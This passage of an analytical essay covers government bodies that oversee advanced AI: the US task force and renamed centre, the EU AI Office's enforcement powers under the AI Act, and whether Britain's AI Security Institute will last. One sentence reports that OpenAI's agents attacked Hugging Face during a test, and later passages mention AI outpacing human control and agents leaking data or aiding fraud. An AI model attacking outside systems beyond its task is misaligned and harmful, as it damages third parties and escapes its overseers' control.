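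By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the centre's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's. The new name matches a September order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that he believes AI's only problem is its branding. For now the term covers everything already defined as AI in federal law, not just systems far more capable than people.

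In late September, executives of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* lists three kinds of commitment: internal evaluations of models, independent external audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, so ignoring it breaks no law. But the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely claimed to comply, because it can act against firms that deceive their customers.

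The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that Trump announced on 4 October, followed the Commission. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the Commission's chair is a vice-chair. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Trump said in his announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, that its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests.

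The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Counting from the announcement, the deadline falls in early February 2027. The charter allows the government to extend the work or transfer it to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Force will recommend ways to respond to incidents under existing legal powers, and officials expect the industry to remain the main manager of risk.

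At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted its charter and asked the president's council of science advisers for three reviews. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the reviews cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses of AI, and the control and accountability of models. Clayton said the members had also set out a way to make sure companies carry out the accord.

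The 120-day deadline applies only to the Force's report, so it isn't evidence that the government expects the danger to end quickly. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton said the government would promote AI and its safety together, as it had with aviation. That comparison suggests indefinite management. He rejected a pause and argued that existing laws on product liability and consumer protection can deal with the harms. The comparison is generous, though, because the centre has no power to take a model out of service, as American regulators can with an aircraft.

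Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a bill that would ban developing superintelligence, with penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

### Europe's powers to intervene

The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, has a role in enforcement as well as monitoring. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the Office to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. The Act's strictest duties for such models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

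The Commission can then proceed in several ways:

- It can demand documents and information from the provider.
- It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It can require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk.
- It can restrict the model's availability in Europe, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
- It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

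For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. That might be cheaper than abandoning a very profitable model, so the power to keep the model out of the European market could matter more than the fine.

Even that power doesn't let the Commission prevent a company from training a dangerous model in California. A model can also do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. MIRI's draft treaty would involve inspectors much earlier and ban new training runs starting at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

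European legislators gave the Office stronger powers than the British institute has, but no clearer end point. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the law periodically and lets it adjust the computing threshold as technology changes. It sets no date or scientific result after which supervision of the most capable models would stop.

### Permanent danger or ordinary bureaucracy

Public bodies rarely have closing dates, so the lack of one is weak evidence that ministers think the danger is permanent. Governments sometimes write an expiry date into a law, especially when it grants unusual powers. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020, for example, set a two-year limit on most of its temporary provisions. But the AI Security Institute has no comparable powers for Parliament to limit. The EU's legislators could have made its powers over AI temporary and didn't, which is slightly stronger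 evidence, but European regulations rarely expire anyway.

The decision to replace the British taskforce is more informative. The government had modelled it on the temporary taskforce that secured Covid-19 vaccines, which ran from 2020 to 2022. But *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary, announced "a more permanent structure" within months, and the government promised "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem" in the founding paper. Ministers would have been less likely to do this if they had expected the danger to pass in three or four years. However, permanence also helps a new body to recruit, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted something lasting to announce at his summit.

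More recent statements lean both ways. In November 2026, the institute's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026; quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Their warning about evidence describes a present lack of knowledge, which research might one day remedy.

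Burnham drew on the letter when he told Parliament that the world was approaching a "tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Although this sounds like a single decisive moment, his proposed principle is that humans must "always" retain control over AI. Somebody would have to keep the world from passing the tipping point, and Burnham suggested no event that would make this unnecessary.

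Governments are preparing to manage AI risk indefinitely, mostly because they haven't decided how it might end. The evidence favours ordinary bureaucracy as the main explanation.

### Whether the watch would last

If governments are to manage AI risk for as long as it exists, their institutes have to stay competent for that long. The British institute has done fairly well so far. It has served three prime ministers from two parties, continued after its parent department was abolished, and received more money.

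However, no Act of Parliament protects the institute. Ministers created, renamed and moved it by announcement. Dunlop (2026), in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, warns that breaking up a department creates uncertainty for staff and partners and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. At the end of November 2026, four months after the move, the institute's website still listed it as part of the department that Burnham had abolished.

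Its leadership has changed too. Jade Leung, who helped build its technical team, left her full-time post as chief technology officer in September for personal reasons, but will continue to advise, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute pays much less than AI companies, so it may find people like her hard to replace.

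A government can also keep an institute open but change what it looks for. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the British institute, its American counterpart and the international network they belong to all dropped "safety" from their names. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members still run joint tests, such as one in 2025 on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks. Testing continued in all three cases, but in Britain the new name coincided with narrower priorities.

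Even a small chance of neglect adds up. If each new government had a 10% chance of ending effective testing, the chance that testing would survive ten governments in a row would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Unlike an existential catastrophe, a lapse can be repaired, because a later government can rebuild the institute. The greatest danger is a lapse that coincides with a sudden advance in AI. The two may coincide more often than by chance, because a government rushing to develop AI has the strongest motive to neglect testing.

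Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore have similar institutes, and Australia opened one in 2026. Having several provides some insurance if one fails, but they could fail together because most of the leading models belong to American companies. If those companies stopped giving foreign governments access, every institute outside the United States could no longer monitor those models.

The EU's arrangement is harder to undo, because changing the AI Act takes a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of member states. Burnham hopes to share the responsibility with more countries. He has offered them the British institute's expertise and asked the institute to publish proposed international standards. He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails,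 and most of the companies that such an agreement would have to cover are based in the US.
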